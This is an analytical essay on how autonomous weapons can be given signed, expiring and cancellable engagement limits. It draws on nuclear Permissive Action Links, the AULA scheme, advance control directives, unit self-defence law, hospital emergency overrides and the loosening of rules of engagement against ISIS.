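The interceptor also needs a list of which settings each key may change, so that a file signed with the battery commander's genuine key cannot change the brigade's limit. Anyone who can edit that list can give themselves any permission on the weapon, so the list needs a stricter lock than the radius does.

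Because the signature protects the file itself, the file can travel by radio or memory stick, even through people the brigade does not fully trust. Anyone who intercepts it may still be able to read it, and an enemy who knew the battery's radius could stay just outside it. Encryption, a separate step, scrambles the contents to prevent this.

On arrival, the interceptor would run several checks:

- whether the signing key has permission to change this limit;
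- whether the file is for this battery and this software version;
- whether its serial number is higher than the last one accepted from the same headquarters;
- whether the approved period has started and has not ended;
- whether the values fall within theatre command's limits.

If any check fails, the interceptor should keep its current settings and report the reason. If all the checks succeed, it should confirm the new serial number to the brigade. If only 38 of the 40 interceptors confirm, the crew needs to know which two did not, because those two may still follow yesterday's limits.

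### Why the weapon must refuse an old file

Suppose Serial 7 sets the 4 km limit until 04:00. At 01:30 a friendly helicopter unit needs the airspace, and the brigade sends Serial 8, which returns the limit to 3 km. Half an hour later, a soldier connects a laptop that had not received Serial 8 and loads Serial 7 again. The brigade signed Serial 7, nobody has altered it, and its period has not ended. If the interceptor checked only those things, it would accept the file and could attack a helicopter 3.5 km away.

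An enemy could also cause this deliberately by recording the old file and sending it again. A signature proves only that the brigade approved the file at some point, so the interceptor has to store the highest serial number it has accepted and reject anything lower. US staffs follow the same principle when they make sure that a force uses only the latest ROE serial, but here the weapon keeps track of the number itself.

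The weapon should reject an old file even if the file would tighten a setting. If the brigade wants its old values back, it should send them again as Serial 9.

Theatre command and the brigade would each number their own files, as headquarters do with ROE messages, so the weapon needs to keep a separate count for each. A file should also contain all the limits its headquarters has set, even if only one has changed. Otherwise, a weapon that missed a new radius in Serial 8 and then received a new threshold in Serial 9 would apply the new threshold with the old radius, a combination nobody had approved.

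Software updates need the same protection, because an old version can have a genuine manufacturer's signature and still contain a fault that a later version fixed. If the new version turns out to be worse and the army wants to go back, the test authority can check that the identification threshold still suits the old version, then re-release it under a new number.

### Expiry and withdrawal

The brigade can cancel a permission early, but the cancellation affects only the interceptors that receive it. An interceptor that does not receive Serial 8 at 01:30 could go on using the 4 km limit until the permission expires at 04:00, two and a half hours later. Approving one hour at a time would have shortened this period, but the battery would have needed several renewals during the night, and one might have failed in the middle of an attack.

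Permissions that loosen a setting should end automatically, but restrictions should stay until somebody lifts them. When the 4 km permission runs out, the limit tightens to 3 km. But if the brigade had cut the limit to 1 km for an hour and that restriction ended automatically, the weapon would gain 2 km of range without anyone checking whether the helicopters had left.

Expiry also depends on the weapon's clock. A clock that runs slow extends every permission, and jamming can cut off the satellite signals that many devices use to correct their time. A weapon that cannot confirm the time could treat its temporary permissions as expired and keep its standing limits.

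Blycha and colleagues would record when an authority legally ends and when the machine stops using it. Commanders could measure the gap between the two in exercises. The system would also let a commander cancel a credential together with every credential that depends on it. If an enemy captured the brigade headquarters, for instance, theatre command could withdraw the brigade's key and the permissions that depended on it. Weapons already out of contact would not receive the message, so stopping them would again depend on their permissions expiring.

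### Permissive Action Links

The closest historical precedent is the Permissive Action Link (PAL), a coded lock on a US nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States was placing nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, including those of its allies. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that President Kennedy and his national security adviser halted these deployments until plans for the locks were under way. US officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a "psychotic" might fire one. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist, lists enemies, terrorists and rogue US troops among the people PALs were meant to stop, but says the original reason was concern about allies.

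Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160*. The order covered all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both US and allied forces. In an attached memo, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, estimated that the work would cost about $23 million and be completed in August 1964.

Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, each technically harder than the one before: to stop a disturbed individual, to meet the legal and political requirements of US control, to prevent unauthorised use by US or allied forces in a crisis or battle, and to make a stolen weapon useless. He thought existing measures already partly met the first aim. The last would need further development, so that a weapon destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. Separating the aims in this way would also help the designers of engagement locks, because a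 lock that stops a tired operator from typing the wrong number may do nothing against an enemy who has captured the weapon.

Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs would have a combination lock over the socket for their arming plug. Troops would keep the plugs for shorter-range weapons in self-destructing safes. Wiesner had no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon, because it was small and troops might carry it far forward. Small drones could be hard to lock for the same reasons.

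Control of the weapon depended on who held the lock's numbers. Wiesner noted that they could be held "at any echelon of command", including by the US officer guarding the weapon. If a headquarters kept the number, the unit could not use the weapon until a message arrived. If the guarding officer had it, the weapon was as ready for use as it had been without the lock, but the lock added little protection against that officer.

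The military's main worry was readiness. Feaver (2017), a political scientist, describes two conflicting aims: nuclear weapons should always work when leaders order their use and never work otherwise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device would improve both safety and readiness. Wiesner replied that the simple locks would not make the weapons less reliable. He accepted that a weapon would not work if its number failed to arrive, but regarded this as a communication and management problem that a headquarters could solve wherever it could already send an order to fire.

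### Was the Minuteman code all zeros?

A dispute about the Minuteman, a silo-launched US nuclear missile, shows how concern for readiness can undermine a lock. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros because it worried more about delay than about an unauthorised launch. The practice allegedly lasted until 1977. In 2014 the military told Congress that no such code had ever enabled a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), relaying a Foreign Policy report.

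Blair (2015) replied with evidence from the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual told crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and its launch checklist had no step for entering another code. The 1978 edition added a step for inserting an unlock code. The 1973 manual does not quite prove Blair's claim, because its instruction covers only normal conditions, and a nuclear launch is not one. The missing step suggests that the zeros stayed in place during a launch, and Blair supports this inference with his own memory and, he writes, that of thousands of other crew members.

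The official history that Blair quotes is more useful because it does not depend on what the digits were. According to Strategic Air Command's history for 1977, the command needed to end the launch centres' ability to launch independently, so it removed the enabling code from them. The code would instead come with the launch order. Before the change, therefore, the crews had the code beside them, whatever it was. A code of eight random digits on the same panel would have been no better at stopping the crew, although it might have stopped an intruder.

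The change came about because the command wanted fewer crews. This meant letting one crew member sleep while on duty, which weakened the rule that two people must watch each other. The new lock made up for the lost human check. Armies might make a similar trade with autonomous weapons by adding a lock and then cutting the number of people who supervise them.

The National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes for the current Minuteman III, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. Once the missile is enabled, the crews must still give what the Air Force calls a launch vote before it can launch.

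### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear lock guards one act that commanders hope never to order, whereas a brigade may change engagement settings several times a day. A brigade with six batteries that each need three changes a day would handle about 540 a month. Crews who had to wait for a code each time would soon want a copy beside the console, as the Minuteman crews had. Letting the battery make changes within its limits would reduce that temptation.

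The locks also differ in what they control after they open. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, describes PALs as one of the first barriers against unauthorised use, in a system that focuses on the period before the president authorises a strike. A PAL does not choose the target or limit how long an attack lasts, but the 3 km limit has to work throughout the battle, alongside limits on time and target type.

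A simple code also works for anyone who learns it, whereas a signed file authorises one change for one unit and period, and the crew can read it without being able to create another valid one. In this respect, modern signatures suit frequent changes much better than the locks of 1962 would have.

Finally, the relative risks of wrongly refusing and wrongly accepting an order differ between nuclear locks and counter-drone batteries. Few people would object to a nuclear lock that refused a doubtful order, but a counter-drone battery that refuses one may lose the depot it protects within a minute. Its designers therefore need to decide separately for each setting what happens when a file is late or damaged.

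### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues' Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) is the most detailed published scheme discussed here for such locks. Their paper is mostly about AI agents in business and government. It leaves a full treatment of autonomous weapons to a later paper, but its defence section explains the main mechanism.

An army would first register each autonomous system and the officer accountable for it. Planners would write the mission plan in the usual format and pair paragraphs of the order with rules that a computer can execute. The approving officer's signature would put both the order and its rules into force. Rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent could also be paired with executable rules. A component called the legal interlock would check each proposed action against the rules before the machine acted. It could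 allow the action, deny it, pass it to a central server, or refer it to a person.

The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. It carries four rules on a dedicated chip and tests each manoeuvre against them, with or without a radio link. Two more rules run on a server, which applies them to the drone's records once contact returns. A cancellation sent while the drone is out of contact doesn't reach it until it reconnects, but the drone's authority also expires at limits set in the plan. On a weapon, the chip would act as a check during the mission, while the server could only find a breach afterwards.

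Authority can only narrow as it passes down a chain of command, as each echelon's limits do. The system can also include a program that learns from an officer's past decisions. This program may restrict the weapon further or request another approval, but it may not loosen any restriction. The signed rules can limit how far the program may tighten restrictions, as with the minimum radius that protected the field hospital.

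For some classes of engagement, AULA would require approval from several designated officers, such as a commander and a military lawyer. Each officer would have a separately run interlock that holds part of a digital credential and releases it only after its own check. The engagement proceeds only when enough parts are combined, so a single compromised component cannot authorise force.

The rule can delay approval or make it unavailable. Suppose each officer is reachable 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Two named officers are then both reachable 81 per cent of the time, whereas at least two out of three are reachable about 97 per cent of the time. In practice, their availability may not be independent, because one jammed radio link could cut off all three. The rule suits planned attacks, or permission to switch off human confirmation, much better than defence against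 an incoming drone.

Blycha and colleagues admit several limits. The commander and the lawyer still have to judge whether an attack distinguishes between civilians and military targets and whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate. The weapon still needs a legal review. Badly drafted rules may do more harm than good, and a weapon out of contact acts on the last instructions it received. The system can slow a large number of requests or require a second approver, and it records who gave each approval, but it cannot make a tired officer think carefully before approving.

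The security claims are also unproven. The paper does not fully describe the attacks the system must resist, or formally prove that authority never grows as it passes down. It leaves some dangers unresolved, including an interlock that forges or suppresses its own records and a malicious operator of the central server. Simulations are under way, but they compare harm caused by AI agents in general, and the paper gives no results or measurements of the delay that each check adds. That delay could make the scheme unusable for a weapon that has only seconds to respond.

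### Maintainers and manufacturers

Maintainers, like commanders and crews, can change a deployed weapon. They replace parts, run tests and adjust sensors, often with access that the crew does not have. They need that access because a fault in the control software may otherwise be impossible to repair.

Maintenance can loosen a setting by accident. If a badly adjusted sensor reads every distance 20 per cent too short, an interceptor with a 3 km limit will attack an object 3.75 km away because it appears to be at 3 km. A replacement computer may arrive with old limits and no record of the latest serial numbers. Maintainers should therefore work with the weapon unable to fire. Before it returns to service, a second person should confirm its software version, limits, serial numbers and sensor adjustments.

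The manufacturer has more power still, because the lock is partly software. A company that can replace the program that checks the radius can change or remove the check, whatever file the brigade has signed. The weapon should therefore require both the manufacturer and the test authority to sign each update. The manufacturer's signature would show that the software is what the company built. The test authority's signature would show that it performed acceptably in the environments where the army plans to use it. The commander would then choose when to install the update, so that forty interceptors don't restart during an attack.

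Requiring a second signature would also help enforce the White House's June 2026 memorandum on unapproved changes by companies, but it would not settle disputes over what a supplier allows its software to do. Blycha and colleagues add a check for changes made after installation. At set points, the weapon would compare its current AI model with the one that lawyers reviewed, and an unauthorised change could end its authority to act.

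A double signature could also delay an urgent repair. If a manufacturer discovered that its software mistook ambulances for trucks, the army could immediately send a signed restriction removing trucks from the target list, and restore trucks to the list only after testing the repaired software.

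## What happens when a unit cannot reach the commander who can unlock a setting?

A battery that wants to exceed its brigade's limits has to ask the brigade, and sometimes nobody can answer in time. The enemy may jam the radio by transmitting noise on the battery's frequencies, or a hill may block the signal. Even when the radio works, an attack can arrive before the reply. A drone flying at 60 metres per second covers 3 km in 50 seconds, and a duty officer at the brigade might need that long just to read the request.

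A crew isolated by jamming may have time to think, because jamming can last for hours, but in a fast attack it can rely only on decisions already made. ROE exist partly for such situations. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* describes them as a way to make commanders' actions reflect national policy, particularly when commanders may be unable to reach higher authority. This practice is documented for people, but any account of how a locked setting should behave in the same situation is inference.

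Which link has failed also matters. A munition that loses contact with its crew has only the settings it took off with. The harder choices arise when a battery loses contact with its brigade, because its crew can still see the screen and control the interceptors.

### Six hours without the brigade

Suppose the counter-drone battery at the supply depot loses contact at 20:00 and regains it at 02:00. Its 3 km radius and 0.90 confidence threshold are both at the brigade's limits, so the crew cannot loosen either. The interceptors have no manual mode.

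During those six hours, four drones of a new type attack the depot one at a time. They fly at 60 metres per second, twice as fast as the older drones. The software gives them a hostility score of only 0.85 because its developers had no pictures of them. At midnight a friendly cargo drone carrying blood for wounded soldiers passes 2.5 km away. The brigade would have warned the battery about it. The software gives the cargo drone a score of 0.92, higher than the attackers' score.

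The army could have designed the lock in four ways:

- Keep the last setting. The battery continues with 3 km and 0.90.
- Return to a tighter setting. The software falls back to 1 km and 0.95 until contact returns.
- Open a pre-delegated permission. Theatre command, the brigade and the test authority have all signed it in advance. If the battery has been out of contact for 15 minutes and a drone has struck the depot, the threshold drops to 0.80, but only within 1.5 km. The battery may not fire beyond that distance.
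- Allow an emergency override. After the first strike, the battery commander enters a reason and lowers the threshold to 0.80 across the whole 3 km.

The table uses the earlier figure of 20 seconds for each attempt to stop a drone, and an assumed 70 per cent chance that each attempt succeeds, independently of the others.

| Design | New drones that hit the depot, on average | Friendly cargo drone | Who bears the main cost |
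|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last setting | 4 of 4 | Attacked | Soldiers at the depot, and the wounded waiting for blood |
| Return to a tighter setting | 4 of 4 | Safe | Soldiers at the depot |
| Pre-delegated permission | 1.9 of 4 | Safe | Soldiers hit before it opens, and friendly aircraft within 1.5 km |
| Emergency override | 1.3 of 4 | Attacked | Friendly aircraft within 3 km, and the commander who must answer for the decision |

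Keeping the last setting gives the worst result in this case because it relies on information about the airspace that was correct at 20:00. The tighter setting saves the cargo drone but weakens the defence against the older, slower drones, which the software recognises, because the battery would have time for one attempt against each instead of five. Falling back to a tighter setting makes more sense for a battery used against vehicles, where the usual consequence is a missed target.

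The override stops the most attackers, because the crew has time for two attempts while a drone crosses 3 km. But the commander is guessing how many friendly aircraft would score above 0.80, because nobody has tested the software at that threshold over that area. The test authority that signed the pre-delegated permission could have measured this beforehand. If the sky were as full of friendly aircraft as it was over Iraq in 2003, the override could easily be the worst of the four options.

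An enemy who knows how the lock responds to lost contact can also exploit it. If losing contact tightens the settings, the enemy can weaken the depot's defences by jamming alone. If losing contact loosens them, the enemy can jam the radio, send one cheap drone, and wait for the battery to shoot at its own side. The crew could also unlock the settings themselves by unplugging the aerial. Requiring both a lost link and an actual strike before the settings loosen makes such tricks harder, but it means the unit must take the first hit.

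### Eisenhower's advance permission

The US government faced a graver version of this problem in the 1950s, when a surprise Soviet attack might have killed the president or cut him off from his forces. President Eisenhower gave certain senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to get his decision. The instructions, which the National Security Archive has published in declassified form, first covered air defence, because bombers might arrive before the president could respond, and later covered retaliation.

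Pre-delegation gave an enemy less reason to attack Washington first, but it also moved a presidential decision to people who might misread events. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach him might start a nuclear war. The order for coded locks in NATO commands followed in 1962.

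Advance permission does not help a commander who still has to wait for the code to a lock. The depot battery's signed file must therefore be on the weapon before the jamming starts, with software that opens it only under the stated conditions. The nuclear case is otherwise a loose comparison, because Eisenhower's instructions were for a catastrophe that never came, so there is no record of how commanders would have used them.

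### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a fuller kind of advance permission, called an "advance control directive". It would govern what an autonomous system may do during a stated period when people cannot communicate with it or intervene. Devitt modelled it on advance care directives, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide.

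The planning behind the directive matters as much as the directive itself. A commander would simulate possible scenarios with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and experienced operators, slowing down fast engagements so that a person could consider each decision and speeding up long, dull patrols. They would then write down the system's permitted options and the conditions that trigger each one. While out of contact, the system would compare what its sensors detect with those scenarios, act within the directive and keep a record for the commander to review.

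Devitt lists nine kinds of content for a directive, including the weapon's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. A directive would also divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander, and cover safety, the recovery of damaged equipment, and records. It would be more informative than a bare limit of 3 km because a later investigator could see what the commander expected to happen.

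Devitt also draws on medical consent, where a patient who agrees to a treatment based on misleading information has not really consented. She argues that a commander who receives only some of the relevant facts likewise cannot be fully responsible for the directive. A brigade commander who signs the 0.80 permission without knowing how the software scores friendly cargo drones would be in that position. The proposal does not specify which level of command should make each decision, but Devitt suggests that higher commanders should understand the directives of the systems below them and accept ultimate responsibility for their deployment.

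Devitt's proposal is untested, and she acknowledges that the medical experience with advance care directives gives reason for caution. The directives date from the 1970s and have helped some patients, but she cites extensive evidence that they have not been linked to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and people struggle to discuss future choices in enough depth. She replies that an army can restrict an autonomous system to a few functions that it can plan for, and that the system will not reverse earlier decisions. This makes the system more predictable, but it doesn't help the depot if the planners never anticipated the new drone.

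A directive could still handle some surprises if its conditions described behaviour instead of listing drone types. A condition covering "any uncrewed aircraft that dives towards the depot after another has struck it" would include a new type of drone that "any drone of types A and B" would miss. But it would also include a damaged friendly drone trying to land.

### Mission command

Many officers would object to the whole approach. Under mission command, a superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. If the orders no longer fit the situation, subordinates are supposed to act on the superior's intent instead of waiting for new ones. The doctrine is intended partly for units that have lost contact with their superiors.

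Devitt gives the example of Goose Green, a British attack during the 1982 Falklands War. Drawing on a later history of the battle, she writes that using a detailed, phased plan instead of mission orders, which would have left more freedom, nearly led to disaster. She also quotes Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian general, who held that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. A locked setting is a small part of such a plan, and it still restricts the unit after the plan has failed.

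Officers who learn that the software will block them may also stop looking for opportunities. A brigade that can unlock every setting may start making the battery's decisions for it, even when the radio works.

One reply is that mission command has never meant unlimited freedom. Superiors who trust a captain's judgement still issue ROE and draw boundaries between units, and a brigade can set wide limits in advance. The doctrine also depends on subordinates who understand intent. Devitt expects orders to machines to be more analytical than orders to people, with many more options and decision paths spelled out, because a soldier can work out the purpose of a vague order. A lock could restrict what the weapon does by itself without reducing the captain's freedom.

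But wide limits add risk even when nobody needs them. To give the battery the threshold of 0.80 it needed for six hours that night, the brigade would have to allow that threshold permanently. Six hours is less than 1 per cent of a 30-day month, and friendly aircraft would run the extra risk for the rest of the month too. A limit that widens only under stated conditions avoids much of this risk, as long as somebody can describe the conditions in advance. For emergencies that nobody can describe in advance, mission command is a strong argument for some kind of override.

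### When a lock meets unit self-defence

Suppose the new drone turns away from the depot and dives at the battery's own crew. Under the US standing rules, no superior may take away the commander's right and duty to defend the unit, yet the brigade's threshold still stops the interceptors from firing. A superior who ordered the crew not to defend itself would plainly contradict the rules, but a locked setting could have the same effect without anyone giving that order.

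A locked setting could also, absurdly, leave a captain explaining to an inquiry why they did not fire a weapon that the lock had disabled. Opinio Juris' *Unit Self-Defence* (2014), a guest post on an international law blog, points out that where unit self-defence is an obligation, a commander can be held accountable for failing to act.

One defence of the lock, also made for the Patriot restriction of 2003, is that the crew keeps its right of self-defence and can still use rifles or take cover. This argument is fair when the unit has other useful weapons, but rather weak when only the interceptors can stop the drone.

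Corn (2016), in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, denies that the right of self-defence is beyond a superior's control. Corn was a US Army lawyer who had worked on a draft revision of the standing rules, though the article gives his personal views. He argues that soldiers on operations act as agents of the state, which gives them their authority to use force, including in self-defence, and may limit it. He sees no adequate legal basis for an independent right that commanders hold against their own superiors.

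Corn's argument also concerns who decides to go to war. If every unit commander had an unrestricted obligation to respond, a captain responding to a minor clash could commit the country to a conflict its government wanted to avoid. Corn would therefore move individual and unit self-defence out of the standing rules and into Enclosure I, the list of supplemental measures, so that superiors could tailor them to each mission. He accepts that nearly every mission would need some such authority and that reasonable people could disagree about the move. The guest post partly supports his view, since it treats unit self-defence as an ROE concept with legal consequences rather than a legal term in itself.

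If Corn is right, self-defence could be treated like any other setting. But the published US rules still exempt it, and some officers regard it as a natural right that no order can lawfully limit. A lock designed for US forces would have to include that exemption.

Two naval disasters that Corn mentions show why neither side can settle the matter by citing deaths. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Investigators concluded that the ROE had already allowed the ship to defend itself before it was hit, so unlocking a setting would not have helped. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a hostile aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. A lock might have prevented this. The Joint Chiefs revised the rules only after both incidents.

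A compromise would be to keep a small zone around the crew that no echelon could lock. The battery needs 20 seconds for one attempt, and a drone flying at 60 metres per second covers 1.2 km in that time, so the zone would have to reach at least that far. A 500-metre zone would give the crew only about 8 seconds. Faster drones would require a larger zone, and at high enough speeds it would cover much of the airspace that the brigade wanted to protect. Units have also used self-defence claims to avoid seeking approval for strikes, so an unlocked zone would need a record of each use.

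### Defending a machine, or the people near it

The battery's commander is defending people, but it is less clear whether anyone may claim self-defence for an uncrewed launcher 10 km from the nearest soldier.

The text of the standing rules partly supports the claim. Blowing up the launcher could count as a hostile act, either as force against designated property or because it impedes the mission. A practical argument is that the launcher may be protecting soldiers elsewhere, who would be easier to kill without it.

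The United States has made a related claim about national self-defence. In June 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed US Global Hawk surveillance aircraft, which Iran said had entered its airspace and the United States said was over international waters. President Trump reportedly ordered strikes in response and then called them off. In January 2020 a US letter to the UN Security Council described the shoot-down as an "armed attack", the term that triggers a state's right of self-defence under the UN Charter. Lucianna Stamper, writing in the Naval Law Review (2021), argues that destroying an uncrewed system can sometimes qualify as an armed attack, even when nobody could have been hurt. She also warns that states may attack such systems in the mistaken belief that nobody will respond with force.

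Her argument concerns what a state may do after its leaders have deliberated, not whether a launcher may fire at whoever approaches it. Corn objects to mixing those levels. He thinks the clause about impeding the mission is far too broad, because outside armed conflict human rights law generally allows lethal force only to protect life, and only as a last resort. His example of a unit self-defence rule requires a threat of death or grievous injury to a member of the unit or of another unit nearby. Nobody is inside the launcher, so a guard system that shot a thief for cutting its cables would fail that test.

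Corn's analysis also casts doubt on the phrase "self-defence by a machine", although applying it to machines is an inference. On his account, even a soldier's authority to fire in self-defence comes from the state. A launcher has no life to protect and cannot owe anyone a duty. A commander may give it permission to protect itself, but that permission is a rule about guarding property, and superiors could withhold it without affecting anyone's right of self-defence.

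The objection is weaker when the attacker is also a machine, because shooting down a drone to save a launcher kills nobody if the identification is correct and the wreckage falls on empty ground. It is also weaker in a declared armed conflict, where the launcher may attack enemy forces under its ordinary mission authority and does not need to rely on self-defence. A sensible default would let an uncrewed weapon use force against objects to protect itself, within its normal limits, but require a person to authorise force against people.

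Whether a unit that cannot reach that commander may defend the people near its weapon depends on who they are. Unit self-defence covers the US soldiers at the depot. If the field hospital 1.4 km away treats local civilians, protecting them counts as collective self-defence, which the battery commander cannot authorise. The crew may not know whether a drone is heading for the depot or the hospital until it is too late to ask. The brigade should therefore seek authority to defend the hospital before the battery deploys.

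### An override for the operator

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, included an override in his design for an "ethical governor". This software would check a robot's planned use of lethal force against rules taken from the law of war and the ROE, and block any action that broke them. Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated a prototype in simulation.

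According to general accounts of the design, the robot's operator could override the governor by stopping an attack it allowed or permitting one it had blocked. Before permitting a blocked attack, the operator would see which rule the attack broke and have to accept responsibility explicitly. The system would record the override for later review.

Letting the operator unlock the setting solves the problem of a unit that cannot reach its brigade, but the operator is also the person the lock is meant to restrain. The protection comes from making the operator stop, read the reason and record their name. That may work well against carelessness but rather badly against anger or panic. Unlocking also takes time and requires a link to the robot, so it would not help with a munition that had lost contact with its crew.

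Arkin's governor combined legal rules with ROE, but the two should not be equally easy to override. An emergency might justify firing beyond a brigade's 3 km limit, since the brigade could have approved the same shot. No emergency makes it lawful to attack an ambulance that is only carrying wounded soldiers. An override should therefore lift only limits that a commander could have lifted, and never legal prohibitions. Limits based on testing fall between these two kinds, and the screen should at least warn the captain that a threshold of 0.80 has unknown error rates.

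### What hospitals found

Hospitals have used emergency overrides on a large scale. Their computers normally restrict each patient's record to certain staff, but a doctor treating an unconscious patient may need to see it at once. Many systems therefore let staff "break the glass" by opening a record outside their permissions and giving a reason. *Fact sheet 14*, Norwegian guidance on access control, allows organisations to let authorised users grant themselves access in this way. The user must record the justification, and the organisation must follow up each case as a departure from normal procedure.

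Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed access logs from a hospital's electronic patient record system and found that staff used exceptions to the normal access controls too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was so large, and so many of the reasons staff gave were standard phrases or uninformative, that auditing it for misuse was infeasible.

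A Norwegian report, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating two scenarios in a fictional hospital system. It judged that a complete audit of extended access would be unfeasible at a large hospital, and that checking even a few per cent of the entries would be a very large job. This supports the point about workload, but because the scenarios were invented, it does not show how often real staff break the rules.

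Reviewing overrides afterwards is a real safeguard only when they are rare, because an army could otherwise have more cases than it can review. Suppose a force has 20 batteries, and each uses its override five times a day. That makes 3,000 cases in a 30-day month. If each review takes an hour, the force needs about 19 full-time reviewers working 160 hours a month. If each battery uses its override only once a month, one person can finish the reviews in half a week.

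We cannot predict from hospital logs how often crews would override a weapon's limits. Staff can open a record quickly and quietly, and many may need the same patient's record in an ordinary week. A crew would expect questions after firing an interceptor, because the launch is loud, uses up ammunition and leaves wreckage. Wrongly opening a record also does a different kind of harm: it damages a patient's privacy. In hospitals the worst danger usually comes from refusing access, so they have good reason to make overrides easy. With a weapon, people can die from a wrong refusal or a wrong permission, and a later review cannot undo those deaths.

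The hospital evidence is more useful for explaining why people use an override. Frequent use may show that the normal permissions do not fit the work, and is not necessarily misconduct. Røstad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in the log gave starting points for meeting the same needs without exceptions, and thought more structured and detailed logging would make this easier. A weapon could automatically record the old and new settings, the state of the radio link and the track that prompted the change, and the captain could add one sentence by voice after the attack. If several batteries kept overriding the same 3 km limit because the new drones were too fast for it, the brigade would have good reason to change the limit.

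## Why are engagement authorities loosened during operations?

Commanders at war often loosen limits after units complain that the rules let targets escape or put soldiers in danger. Limits can loosen in three ways. A commander with the power to do so may delegate an authority or raise a limit by order. A unit may relabel what it is doing to fit an authority it already has. Practice may also drift away from the written rule over months, without anyone deciding to change it.

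There is published evidence for all three, though its quality varies. The cases concern people deciding on attacks, so any conclusion about software locks is an inference.

### Delegation in the war against Islamic State

US forces already tie the level of approval for a planned strike to the harm it might do. Staff use computer models, historical data and field tests to estimate the danger to civilians. As the estimated danger rises, forces must take stricter precautions and eventually get approval from a more senior commander, according to the legal website Lawfare.

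Early in the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, the head of US Central Command decided how much risk to civilians was acceptable. From autumn 2015 the Pentagon gave more of this authority to Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the task force fighting the war, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). Asking Central Command took time, and a fleeting target could be gone before the answer came. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that the coalition's spokesman called the move "incremental" and said the task force commander or his deputy could now make the decision.

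Military Times, citing Pentagon data and interviews with officials, also found that the campaign now allowed higher levels of civilian casualties. This change is separate from delegation, because a general can pass a decision down one echelon without raising the casualty limit, or raise the limit without passing anything down. A weapon's software would record who holds a limit and the limit's value as separate entries. A log that recorded only "authority delegated" would omit the rise in the casualty limit in 2015.

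Another coalition spokesman, Colonel Scrocca, made a similar distinction when strike procedures changed in Iraq. According to The Cipher Brief, he said the aim was to support Iraqi forces faster, and that every strike still had to meet the same standard and be approved by both a coalition officer and an Iraqi officer.

It is hard to tell how much harm the delegation caused, because the fighting also moved into crowded cities. After the 2017 battle for Raqqa in Syria, the official count was 178 civilians "more likely than not" killed by US air strikes and artillery. Outside groups attributed 744 deaths to US strikes. Both figures come from *Civilian Casualties*, a RAND article reposted by Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently. The Pentagon had asked RAND, a research organisation, to study the battle. The two counts differ by a factor of four, so nobody can work out what share of the deaths came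 from moving approval down an echelon.

### Talon Anvil and the self-defence label

Talon Anvil was a secret US cell that chose targets for air strikes against ISIS between 2014 and 2019. It had about 20 people, mostly from Delta Force, an elite US Army unit. New York Times reporters described it in December 2021. One of them, Dave Philipps, estimated in a Fresh Air radio interview, *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*, that the cell launched 80 or 90 per cent of the strikes, although the exact number is secret. Elsewhere, the New York Times gives a more cautious estimate of "a significant portion" of the air war.

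An ordinary strike required a period of watching for civilians, evidence of enemy activity, and approval from a commander, who might have a lawyer sitting alongside. A strike in defence of US or allied forces could skip all of this. According to Philipps, the commander too often answered "no" or "wait", so the cell began to label most of its strikes as self-defence, including some against people far behind the front line.

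The most senior enlisted Delta Force soldier on duty, often a sergeant, had authority to order strikes, according to The Week's *NYT: Secret anti-ISIS strike cell showed reckless disregard for civilian casualties*. Since Philipps also describes a commander who could refuse, the sergeant's authority probably covered only the strikes that the cell called defensive. If so, calling a strike defensive also moved the decision down several levels of command without anyone ordering the change.

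In March 2017 the cell was preparing for an advance by allied Syrian forces along the Euphrates. Philipps says the cell told the drone crew that it wanted to use up every weapon on board that morning. The cell had intelligence that a building in the village of Karama was an ISIS command centre, but the drone's sensors found no movement and no enemy radios or phones. The crew wanted to wait and watch, but the cell ordered a strike with a 500-pound bomb. The video then showed women and children stumbling out. The team counted more than two dozen dead or seriously injured and reported them. When the newspaper later asked about the strike, Central Command replied that no such thing had happened.

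Some evidence suggests a wider pattern. Larry Lewis, an expert on civilian casualties who reviewed the campaign for the Pentagon in 2018, found that the proportion of civilian casualties rose every year the cell operated in Syria, reaching about ten times the rate for similar operations in Afghanistan. But Syria had its own dangers, and comparing two wars cannot isolate the effect of one label. The Times of Israel's *Covert US army unit tasked with fighting IS repeatedly killed civilians* reports that several current and former senior Special Operations officers denied any widespread pattern of reckless strikes.

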